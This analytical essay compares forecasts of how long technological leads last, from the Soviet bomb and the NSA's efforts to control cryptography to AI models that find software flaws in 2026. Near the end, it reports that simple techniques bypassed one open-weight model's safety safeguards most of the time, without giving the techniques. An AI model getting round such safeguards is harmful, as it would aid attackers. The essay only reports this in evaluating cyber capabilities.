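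The defence works better for the Manhattan Project than for the missile gap. In 1942 the Americans could do little to find out about Germany's plans in time, and only a bomb of their own seemed likely to deter a German one. In 1957 some of the best remedies would have been useful however many missiles the Soviets had. The Gaither panel said that putting bombers on alert would cure their vulnerability to a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, and it recommended warning radars and dispersal against missiles. A force of 600 American ICBMs was much harder to justify without the high estimates of Soviet missiles.

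### The direction of the errors

Before 1949 most American forecasters overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build its first atomic bomb. In the 1950s they credited it with bombers and missiles it did not have. The shock of the 1949 Soviet test partly explains the change, but the later forecasts were also about the size of a force rather than the date of a first weapon. The Soviet Union was quick to produce its first atomic bomb and its first ICBM, but slow to build long-range bombers and missiles in quantity. Anyone who treated an early first test as a sign of early mass production would therefore have overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces.

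In most of these cases the forecasters also misjudged a decision. Stalin put all the resources he could into the bomb, while Germany's leaders chose not to, and Khrushchev waited for a better missile. Forecasters could not tell what a country would decide just by knowing about its factories and physicists. This problem came up in January 1960, when senators attacked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, because the agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build as well as what they could build. The senators suspected that the change was a trick to make the missile gap disappear. The new estimates were lower, but they were still far too high.

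After the missile gap, the error changed direction again. In a 1976 essay collected in Zarate and Sokolski (2009), *Nuclear Heuristics*, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned in 1958 that American bombers were vulnerable, compared the Pentagon's long-range forecasts of the 1960s with what the Soviet Union built. From 1962 to 1969, successive secretaries of defence predicted too few new Soviet ICBM silos, and the forecasts got worse. Wohlstetter suspected that officials were overcorrecting for their earlier embarrassment. They had also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to threaten a few cities.

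Wohlstetter wanted to refute the claim that exaggerated threats drove the arms race, and he chose his measure accordingly. He ignored silos that analysts already knew about and scored only the additions they predicted. That is the right way to test forecasting, because counting finished silos makes any forecast look better. By then satellites let analysts count the silos under construction, and their estimates of how many of those would be finished on time were only about 3 per cent too low. For silos that the Soviet Union had not yet started, they forecast about a third of the number it went on to build.

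## The attempt to keep control of cryptography, 1975 to 2000

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own messages, began to fear losing its lead in cryptography to American universities and companies. Boak (1981) told new staff in his lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, that the agency had enjoyed a "near-monopoly" of American cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970, when companies began to see a market for encryption.

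US agencies made the closing-window argument twice in the next 25 years. In the late 1970s, the NSA wanted to restrain academic research on cryptography before foreign governments learned from it. Between 1993 and 1997, the FBI and the NSA wanted companies to build government access to encrypted messages into their products before strong encryption became universal.

### What public-key cryptography made possible

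People who wanted to exchange encrypted messages used to need a shared secret key, delivered in advance. Armies and embassies could send keys by courier, but this was impractical for strangers on a computer network. In November 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way to avoid sharing a secret key in advance. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a practical version, RSA, which is secure as long as nobody can factor the product of two very large primes. In principle, anyone with a computer could now send messages that the NSA could not read, including foreign governments, which could learn the methods from journals.

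Diffie and Hellman also showed how two strangers can agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. They publicly choose a prime $p$ and a number $g$. One picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, and the other picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret, so both arrive at $g^{ab} \bmod p$. With $p=23$, $g=5$, $a=6$ and $b=15$, they send each other 8 and 19, and both end up with 2. An eavesdropper could work out $a$ or $b$ from numbers this small, but not from numbers hundreds of digits long.

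### Inman's three options

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977. At almost the same time, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering institute that published Hellman's work, warning that papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that Meyer had acted on his own, but the press treated the letter as a threat from the agency. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer promised to defend Hellman but warned him that the university could not go to jail for him. Because a professor could better withstand a long court case, Hellman presented two of his students' papers in their place at a conference that October, and nobody prosecuted him.

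Inman asked a panel of senior NSA officials what to do. The agency's once-secret history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), lists the three options they gave him:

1. Do nothing.
2. Ask Congress for new controls.
3. Persuade companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily.

G Group, whose code-breakers worked on Third World countries, supported the first option, which was to do nothing. They feared that any public argument would draw attention to weak codes and lead those countries to buy better equipment, so that acting would itself shorten the lead. The panel rejected this option because it judged that the damage was already too serious.

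Inman tried legislation first. His lawyers drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act, which would have let a new board restrict the spread of sensitive work for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Johnson calls the draft "dead on arrival" because Congress and President Carter both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

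That left the NSA with persuasion. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning of "serious dangers" from the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information. Talks with academics led to a five-member board, a minority of whose members came from the NSA. Researchers could voluntarily submit papers to it before publication. Hellman voted for the arrangement, which lasted about a decade, and the board asked for very few changes.

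The NSA had more influence over research funding, since the National Science Foundation let it comment on grant proposals. But the NSA had not objected to the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, because his proposal was too general for the reviewers to predict what the research would produce.

### The 56-bit key

The NSA also influenced the first public encryption standard. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards invited companies to propose a method for protecting unclassified government data. It eventually chose one from IBM, and the resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect in 1977. Someone who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key, and each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the work. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and IBM and the NSA settled on 56. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 1/256 of the work needed for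 64-bit keys and 256 times the work needed for 48-bit keys.

Inman said publicly in 1979 that the NSA had not tampered with DES to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs calls this misleading at best, given what declassified papers later revealed about the key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had said more gently that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Inman has since explained that the agency wanted encryption strong enough to keep out a company's competitors, but not a country determined to break it.

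A short key gives its sponsor a temporary lead, because computers get cheaper and eventually anyone can try every key. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to break DES would cost $10–12 million and take between six months and ten years to go through all the keys. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years, and as far as the public record shows, they were right. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in under three days with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

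By then DES was well past its intended life. The NSA had proposed a stronger replacement in 1987, but the banks had spent a lot on DES equipment and asked to keep it.

### Supply without demand

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people took up the new cryptography much more slowly than he had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." He said that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, and that the harm to national security was smaller than he had feared.

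The agency had early signs of this. In 1979 an outside panel told Inman that G Group's code-breaking was at an all-time peak. Two years later Boak observed that there had been "no rush" to buy encryption equipment, even though the government had endorsed DES. He thought customers might be much less worried about eavesdroppers than the NSA had assumed.

Inman's forecast had no date, so it cannot be scored like the forecasts of the Soviet bomb, but it erred in the opposite direction because the NSA expected to lose its lead sooner than it did. The agency was right that the knowledge had spread, since MIT received 7,000 requests for the report on RSA. But a published method hides messages only once somebody turns it into a product and other people buy it and use it properly. Hellman pointed out that even people with good encryption often chose bad keys.

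The NSA was partly responsible for the slow uptake of encryption, which makes the forecast harder to judge. It kept stronger methods out of the national standard, and export controls discouraged companies from selling them. But customers were slow to buy even the encryption that the government recommended, so lack of interest probably mattered more in the early years.

Inman also said that in the 1970s he had wanted to know how much the researchers' work would damage the NSA's ability to collect intelligence, but that he would now ask how soon they could supply systems that protected companies' secrets as well as the government's. He gave the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of how weak commercial security can harm the country. What American companies would lose without good encryption had carried little weight in the original argument. Hellman had made the same point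 to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, calling inadequate commercial cryptography "an internal national security threat".

According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), from the mid-1990s the NSA helped to secure private networks, although it knew that its targets could use the same protection.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a small, cheap device that would encrypt calls. The FBI had worried less about cryptography than the NSA had, but it now took the lead in calling for restrictions, as Banisar notes in *Stopping Science*. In a classified report that year, the FBI warned that unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals. It wanted to ban any encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time.

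The Clinton administration chose a milder policy in 1993. Under key escrow, people would get strong encryption, but a third party would keep a copy of each key for the authorities. The first product was the Clipper chip, a voluntary standard designed for telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data containing that call's key, locked with the chip's permanent key. Police with a court order could collect the two halves, unlock the block and listen. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin quote Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, recalling that Vice President Al Gore thought the scheme "elegantly addresses the issue".

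In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for two people to use the government's own strong encryption without the police being able to recover the key. The receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the block looked genuine, but it checked this with a checksum of only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. Blaze's prototype could test a block in 38 milliseconds and took about 42 minutes on average to find a false one that passed. That delay was impractical before a telephone call but not before sending a file.

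### Freeh's window

FBI director Louis Freeh made the closing-window argument most clearly in his July 1996 Senate testimony, *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*. He conceded that strong encryption was already available abroad, but said it was "simply not ubiquitous" and not yet part of the basic operating systems people used there. He argued that if American companies built key escrow into their products first, those products could become the world standard, and that criminals would mostly use them too because they also had to deal with banks and other legitimate organisations.

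Freeh wanted to convert the United States' temporary dominance of the software market into lasting access for the police. A year later, in *Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), he told senators that widespread encryption without key recovery, the newer name for key escrow, "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime". He rejected a policy of "wait and see" and said Congress had to decide now.

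His figures were small. Encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, the number of computer-related cases involving encryption or password protection had risen from 20 to 140. Their share of all computer-related cases rose less, from 2 to 7 per cent, which implies that the total had doubled from about 1,000 to about 2,000. The count included files protected only by a password.

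The government relied mainly on export controls. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Finding a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as finding a 40-bit one. Many companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one at home too.

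In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The government would check their progress every six months. *Influencing Software Usage* notes that several companies agreed to support key recovery to get export licences, including Netscape, which made a leading web browser. An industry alliance for key recovery grew from eleven companies to more than fifty.

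### Why key escrow collapsed

The policy was effectively over by the end of 1997, and in January 2000 the government lifted most limits on exporting encryption. To find out why, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had taken part in the debate, including officials, lobbyists and cryptographers. Most gave the greatest weight to the industry's argument that foreign customers would not buy products to which the American government had a key.

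American encryption products did face foreign competition. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. The plan also failed to gain international support. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October.

Other objections had less influence. The flaw Blaze found was embarrassing, but the policy lasted another three years. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers warned that a key-recovery system on this scale would be less secure, very expensive and beyond anyone's experience. The export rules had odd results, such as allowing a cryptography textbook to go abroad but not a disk containing the code printed in it. A federal judge in California held that source code was speech, which cast doubt on the rules, but judges elsewhere disagreed about whether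 the rules were lawful. The White House official who co-chaired the committee on encryption said that the court cases never came up in briefings to senior officials.

The recollections of eleven people more than twenty years later are not conclusive, and some of the eleven had lobbied for the industry. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings and the public's concern for privacy mattered most. Baker doubted the commercial objection was true, though he said nobody relies on the NSA for market research. He thought companies could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities.

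The government may also have found it easy to give up because it had little to lose at the time. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German paper on intercepting encrypted messages, suggests that it gave up partly because much of the world's traffic was moving to the internet, where it travelled unencrypted. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly supported Clipper, later said that the FBI had not had much trouble with encryption.

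### Scoring the forecast against the wiretap reports

Since 2000, American courts have had to publish how often police encounter encryption during wiretaps and how often it stops them from reading the messages. U.S. Courts reported 22 encounters in the first year and 16 in 2001, and police read the messages every time. Reinhold, writing on a cryptography mailing list, quoted later reports of 16 encounters in 2002 and one in 2003. According to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*, encryption defeated none of the 109 wiretaps in which police encountered it between 2000 and 2011.

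The later figures come from International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%* for 2013, The Washington Times (2016) for 2015, Chesbro on Security's *Wiretap Reports* (2017) for 2016, the U.S. Courts report for 2024, and U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. These figures leave out wiretaps that prosecutors reported late.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Police could not read |
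|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 22 | 0 |
| 2001 | 16 | 0 |
| 2002 | 16 | 0 |
| 2003 | 1 | 0 |
| 2012 | 15 | 4 |
| 2013 | 41 | 9 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2016 | 125 | 101 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

Freeh gave no rate of growth, but if the doubling he reported for 1996 had continued, encryption would have frustrated 192 intercepts in 2000. The courts reported no such cases that year, and none until 2012, fifteen years after he told Congress that it could not wait. The courts' figures leave out national-security wiretaps, but the gap is too large for that omission to justify his claim of urgency.

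His longer-term forecast was much more accurate. In 2015 encryption defeated fewer than 0.3 per cent of authorised wiretaps. In 2025 it defeated 28 per cent, or about 35 per cent of those for which prosecutors filed reports. The number of encounters with encryption fell slightly that year, but the total number of wiretaps also fell, from 2,297 to 1,735.

#### Going dark, or more to see?

The FBI calls this problem "going dark". If the FBI is right, the table may understate the loss, because police have little reason to seek a wiretap on a service they know they cannot read. The total number of wiretaps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025, which is consistent with investigators giving up on them. But the courts attribute part of the latest fall to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog in 2024 and cut its wiretaps from 1,157 to 416.

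For years, sceptics had the stronger case on the numbers. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the 2015 wiretap figures to argue that the problem was shrinking, just before they rose nearly tenfold in one year. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitting that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data". In 2018 the FBI withdrew its figure of nearly 7,800 locked phones because it had counted many of them more than once. The wiretap reports have faults too. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* cites a 2021 study for the courts which found that county prosecutors may each interpret the reporting form differently.

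The main reply to the "going dark" argument is that other kinds of data grew much faster than encryption spread. Mobile phones leave a record of where their owners have been, and companies store photographs, contacts and copies of messages. Little of this existed when Freeh testified. Intelligence agencies also benefited from the growth in data. Under PRISM, which began in 2007, the NSA collected data from large internet companies, and this led to more than 77,000 intelligence reports, according to an internal document. The agency also had covert methods, including rigged cipher machines and undisclosed software flaws.

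None of this fully replaces a wiretap, because a location record does not reveal what two people said. But the devastation Freeh predicted has not happened. The American murder rate was lower in 2024 than in 1997, though for many reasons unrelated to wiretaps. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) counts 5,633 arrests from wiretap investigations in 2025, 3 per cent more than the year before, although convictions fell by 30 per cent.

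Freeh was right that key recovery would be hard to add later, and the window for key escrow closed roughly as he had warned. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case when an outside company got in through a technical flaw. Jarvis and Martin quote Jim Dempsey, who had opposed key escrow, as saying that inertia favoured the government in the 1990s and favours industry now. But the harm came much later than Freeh had implied, and by then police had many other sources of evidence.

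### The delayed cost of export-grade encryption

Key escrow never came into general use, but the export limits shaped products. In the 1990s web browsers and servers included an "export-grade" mode with 40-bit keys for messages and 512-bit RSA keys for setting up the connection. RSA keys have to be longer because factoring a number is much easier than trying every key of the same length. After the limits ended in 2000, many servers kept the old mode so that they could still work with old software, and most of their owners forgot about it.

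In March 2015 researchers at the French institute Inria and at Microsoft announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the site offered an export-grade key. Programming errors made many browsers accept it even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker then had to factor a 512-bit number, which by 2015 took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so one calculation could expose many connections. More than a third of websites with trusted encryption certificates were vulnerable.

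Two months later, a team that included some of the same researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so it worked even on browsers without the FREAK errors. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of preliminary calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

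There is no public evidence that criminals or spies used either attack before the researchers found it, so the known harm is mostly the work of repairing software and the years people were left exposed. But the weak keys were meant to give American agencies an advantage over foreigners, and by 2015 anyone with $100 could share that advantage, including against the FBI and NSA websites, which were among those vulnerable to FREAK.

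## Secret leads in code-breaking and software flaws, 1950 to 2026

The rigged cipher machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption equipment to governments. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's intelligence service, secretly bought the firm in equal shares. When American officials argued publicly for key escrow in the 1990s, the CIA owned a company that sold foreign governments codes the CIA could break. An intelligence agency gains a similar advantage when it finds a software flaw and tells nobody, because it can use the flaw until someone else finds it or the maker repairs it. In both cases, the agency has to guess how long the secret will last.

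### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded the firm, had sold the US government the design of its wartime field cipher machine for $8.6 million. After the war most countries used his equipment, and American code-breakers could read their messages. The main exception was the Soviet Union, which changed all its systems in 1948 and supplied new ones to North Korea. The Americans could not read North Korea's traffic when it invaded the South two years later, or at any time during the war that followed.

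Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history based partly on leaked CIA and BND papers, describes how the American cryptologist William Friedman came to fear that the United States would lose access to the foreign messages it could still read. After visiting his friend Hagelin's factory in 1946, Friedman reported that better machines would eventually make such messages much harder to read. In 1950 he proposed paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell only machines that the Americans could break, and to let the CIA control sales of a secure new model. Otherwise, he warned, "we will be blind within a few years". The committee in charge did not trust Hagelin and rejected the proposal, then rejected a revised version in 1951.

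Friedman was right about the technology. In 1952 Hagelin sent him a nearly finished prototype of the new machine, and none of the methods the Americans had for breaking the old machines worked on it. But the Americans did not lose their ability to read coded messages as he had forecast, because Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted the deal. He told them who his customers were and kept them informed about his designs. Friedman's forecast, like NSC 68's warning about 1954, was conditional, and an informal agreement was enough to prevent the loss for a while.

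That arrangement depended on Hagelin's goodwill and on his sales. In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the new machines to countries on the Americans' forbidden list. He was 65 and thinking of leaving the company to his son or selling it to Siemens. The NSA still opposed buying the company because it thought the risk was too great and expected to break at least some of the new machines' traffic anyway. The CIA took over the negotiations in 1958, and the purchase followed in 1970.

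The two agencies paid $5.75 million for the whole company, less than the US government had paid for the one wartime design. According to *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020), they then controlled the company's hiring, technology, algorithms and choice of sales targets. Some customers received secure machines and others received what the Americans called "readable" ones. A readable machine still turned a message into apparent gibberish that the customer's other machines could decrypt, so nothing seemed wrong. But its algorithm had a weakness, and anyone who knew about it could recover the message with far less work than the customer believed.

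More than a hundred countries bought rigged machines. The Americans monitored Egypt's negotiating strategy at Camp David in 1978, read more than 19,000 messages during the Iran–Iraq War, and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. The CIA became the company's sole owner in 1994, 24 years after the purchase, so it evidently still valued the company. Journalists revealed the ownership in February 2020. According to Kornbluh, the machines were rigged for more than half a century, whereas Friedman had feared that the Americans had only a few years left.

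Secrecy only partly explains why the lead lasted. Journalists and customers repeatedly found signs of the rigging, and a Baltimore newspaper published an investigation of it in 1995. Many customers lacked the resources to test their machines properly or build their own, and the agencies had capable people inside the company to reassure them. The owners made a temporary lead last by buying the leading supplier, whose better machines had threatened it. They could not do the same to a rival that built its own equipment, as the Soviet Union did.

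Crypto AG's half-century is weak evidence of how long secret leads usually last. The operation is famous because it worked so well, and the CIA, which ran it, wrote the internal history that calls it the intelligence coup of the century. Operations that failed within a year or two are less likely to have left a history worth leaking, and those that still work remain secret.

### "Nobody but us"

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not know about. A government that discovers one can report it, which protects everyone who uses the program, or keep it for spying, which leaves its own citizens exposed. Under the NSA's rule of thumb, known as "nobody but us", the agency may keep a flaw if nobody else is likely to be able to use it, for instance because doing so takes enormous computing power or rare skill.

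The doctrine includes an estimate of the window, because it assumes that rivals will not obtain the flaw while the agency still wants to use it. Whether that is true depends on how often others find the same flaw independently.

In 2017 two teams tried to measure how often different people find the same software flaw. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days that already had working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, and checked which had since become public. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard used public records of flaws in popular software, such as web browsers, to count how often a second person reported a flaw already found. Their yearly rate was considerably higher than RAND's.

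Much of the difference comes from which flaws and rediscoveries each team could see. RAND studied flaws that professionals had chosen to keep secret, presumably because they were useful and hard to find, and it counted a rediscovery only if it became public. If a Russian agency had found the same flaw and also kept quiet, RAND could not have known. The Harvard team studied reported flaws in programs that many researchers search with similar tools, so duplicates were more likely. But makers usually repair a flaw soon after the first report, which leaves less time for a second person to find it.

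RAND's collection looks more like a government's stock, so its rediscovery rate is probably the better starting point. But that rate is a lower limit because it excludes secret rediscoveries, which should worry a government most.

#### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

Suppose that the chance $r$ of rediscovery is the same every year. The chance that a flaw is still secret after $t$ years is then $(1-r)^t$, and its expected lifetime is

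$$\frac{1}{-\ln(1-r)}.$$

If $r$ is 10 per cent, the expected lifetime is about 9.5 years. Half of such flaws will be gone after 6.6 years, but a few will last for decades and raise the average. If $r$ is 20 per cent, the expected lifetime is about 4.5 years. These rates are illustrative and do not come from either study.

An agency rarely holds just one flaw, so a lead of nine and a half years is less comfortable than it sounds. If it holds fifty, at a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a year, it should expect others to find five of them in the first year. The chance that all fifty stay secret for that year is about 0.5 per cent. The agency may not notice which five others have found, and until it does, it will keep leaving its own country open to whoever found them.

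#### EternalBlue

An agency's secret exploits can also be stolen. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret for years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other NSA tools. Within weeks, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. WannaCry hit computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix before the leak, but many owners had not installed it.

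If thieves had a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing an agency's stock of flaws, a flaw with a 10 per cent rediscovery rate would have an expected lifetime of 6.4 years instead of 9.5. That average understates the harm, because the agency loses one flaw to a rediscovery but can lose all of them on the same day to a theft, which also gives the thieves finished tools. A "nobody but us" judgement estimates what rivals can find, and EternalBlue shows that this estimate is of little use if rivals can steal the flaw.

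### Claude Mythos Preview

All these calculations assume that people keep searching for flaws at about the same rate. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could do much of the searching by itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

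If 10 per cent of the remaining hidden flaws were found each year, about 6 per cent would stay hidden for 27 years, so a few very old ones are not surprising. But the discovery rate changed. If AI raised it to 50 per cent a year, the expected remaining lifetime of a secret flaw would fall from 9.5 years to 1.4, however long it had already stayed hidden. An agency that relied on its past experience would then greatly overestimate how long its stock of flaws would stay secret.

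Anthropic was now in a position somewhat like an intelligence agency's. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Anthropic chose to report the flaws. Where a repair was not ready, it published a hash, a digital fingerprint that hid the details of the flaw but would let the company prove later what it had found. It kept the model from the public and gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

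Anthropic made a closing-window argument for defence. It wrote that "it will not be long" before others had the same ability, that defenders needed to "act now", and that the project could give them a durable advantage. Defenders were to gain that advantage by using their temporary lead to repair flaws, since a flaw that everyone has fixed is no use to an attacker, however good the attacker's model.

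#### How long others took

The April announcement gave no estimate of how long the lead would last. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and by then an executive at the security firm Corridor, told Platformer that there were "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding flaws. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

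At least one other company already had a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted the result on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, and added that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores on expert-level tasks as 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

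Schneier, one of the Harvard researchers, thought even less was needed. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), he pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, although its users had to give it more help.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested two models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to an Anthropic model released four months earlier.

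Chinese companies released two stronger models that summer. The table gives the order of events, with each model's ability in finding and exploiting flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | selected defenders | best model announced so far |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | the public, with safeguards | level with Mythos Preview |
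| 16 June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | anyone, as open weights | level with closed models of November 2025 to February 2026 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | the public, with open weights due by 27 July | well below the best closed models |
| 25 August | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | anyone, as open weights | level with the best at finding flaws, behind at building exploits |

Kimi K3's results show that the catching up was uneven. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But on a set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so for 20.

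GLM-5.3 came four weeks after Kimi K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights by two weeks because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

#### Was the estimate right?

According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding flaws, and Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 83.8 per cent. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. Stamos's forecast was about finding flaws. He allowed about six months, and the weights came out after four and a half, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.77. His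 forecast was more accurate than nearly all the forecasts of the Soviet bomb, although its shorter horizon made it easier.

Anthropic's estimate is harder to score because it was about "many" companies. GLM-5.3 appeared 12 weeks after Anthropic gave its range of 6 to 12 months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. If one such model is enough to end the lead, it lasted less than half of Anthropic's minimum, but if many companies must have one, the estimate could still prove correct, since the range runs until June 2027.

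Anthropic had commercial reasons to call its own model dangerous and a competitor's model unsafe, so its claims are not conclusive evidence. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates GLM-5.3 lower, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. By that measure, GLM-5.3 in August matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The disagreement may be partly about dates, because Anthropic had been using its model for some weeks before the announcement, and it is probably also partly about which skill to measure. By the end of August, the lead in finding flaws had gone, while the lead in turning them into working exploits had shrunk but may well have survived.

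In any case, the forecast overestimated how long the lead would last, as with the Soviet bomb, and the dates do not fit the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated the urgency to promote its product. One reason for such errors is that the technology was speeding up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Even a short lead can therefore be valuable to defenders who use it.

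#### What the head start achieved

By early June the first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and expected that hundreds of thousands would eventually need access to such tools. About 200 organisations therefore had the head start, and everyone else depended on them to pass on the benefit. Many of the 200 maintain software that the rest of the world uses, so their repairs can protect others too.

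*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in late June that open-weight progress had made it pointless to restrict the model. That was premature, since Kimi K3 was still far behind a month later. The time gained from a lead also remains valuable after the lead ends, because flaws repaired in that time stay repaired. The open models helped defenders too. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects.

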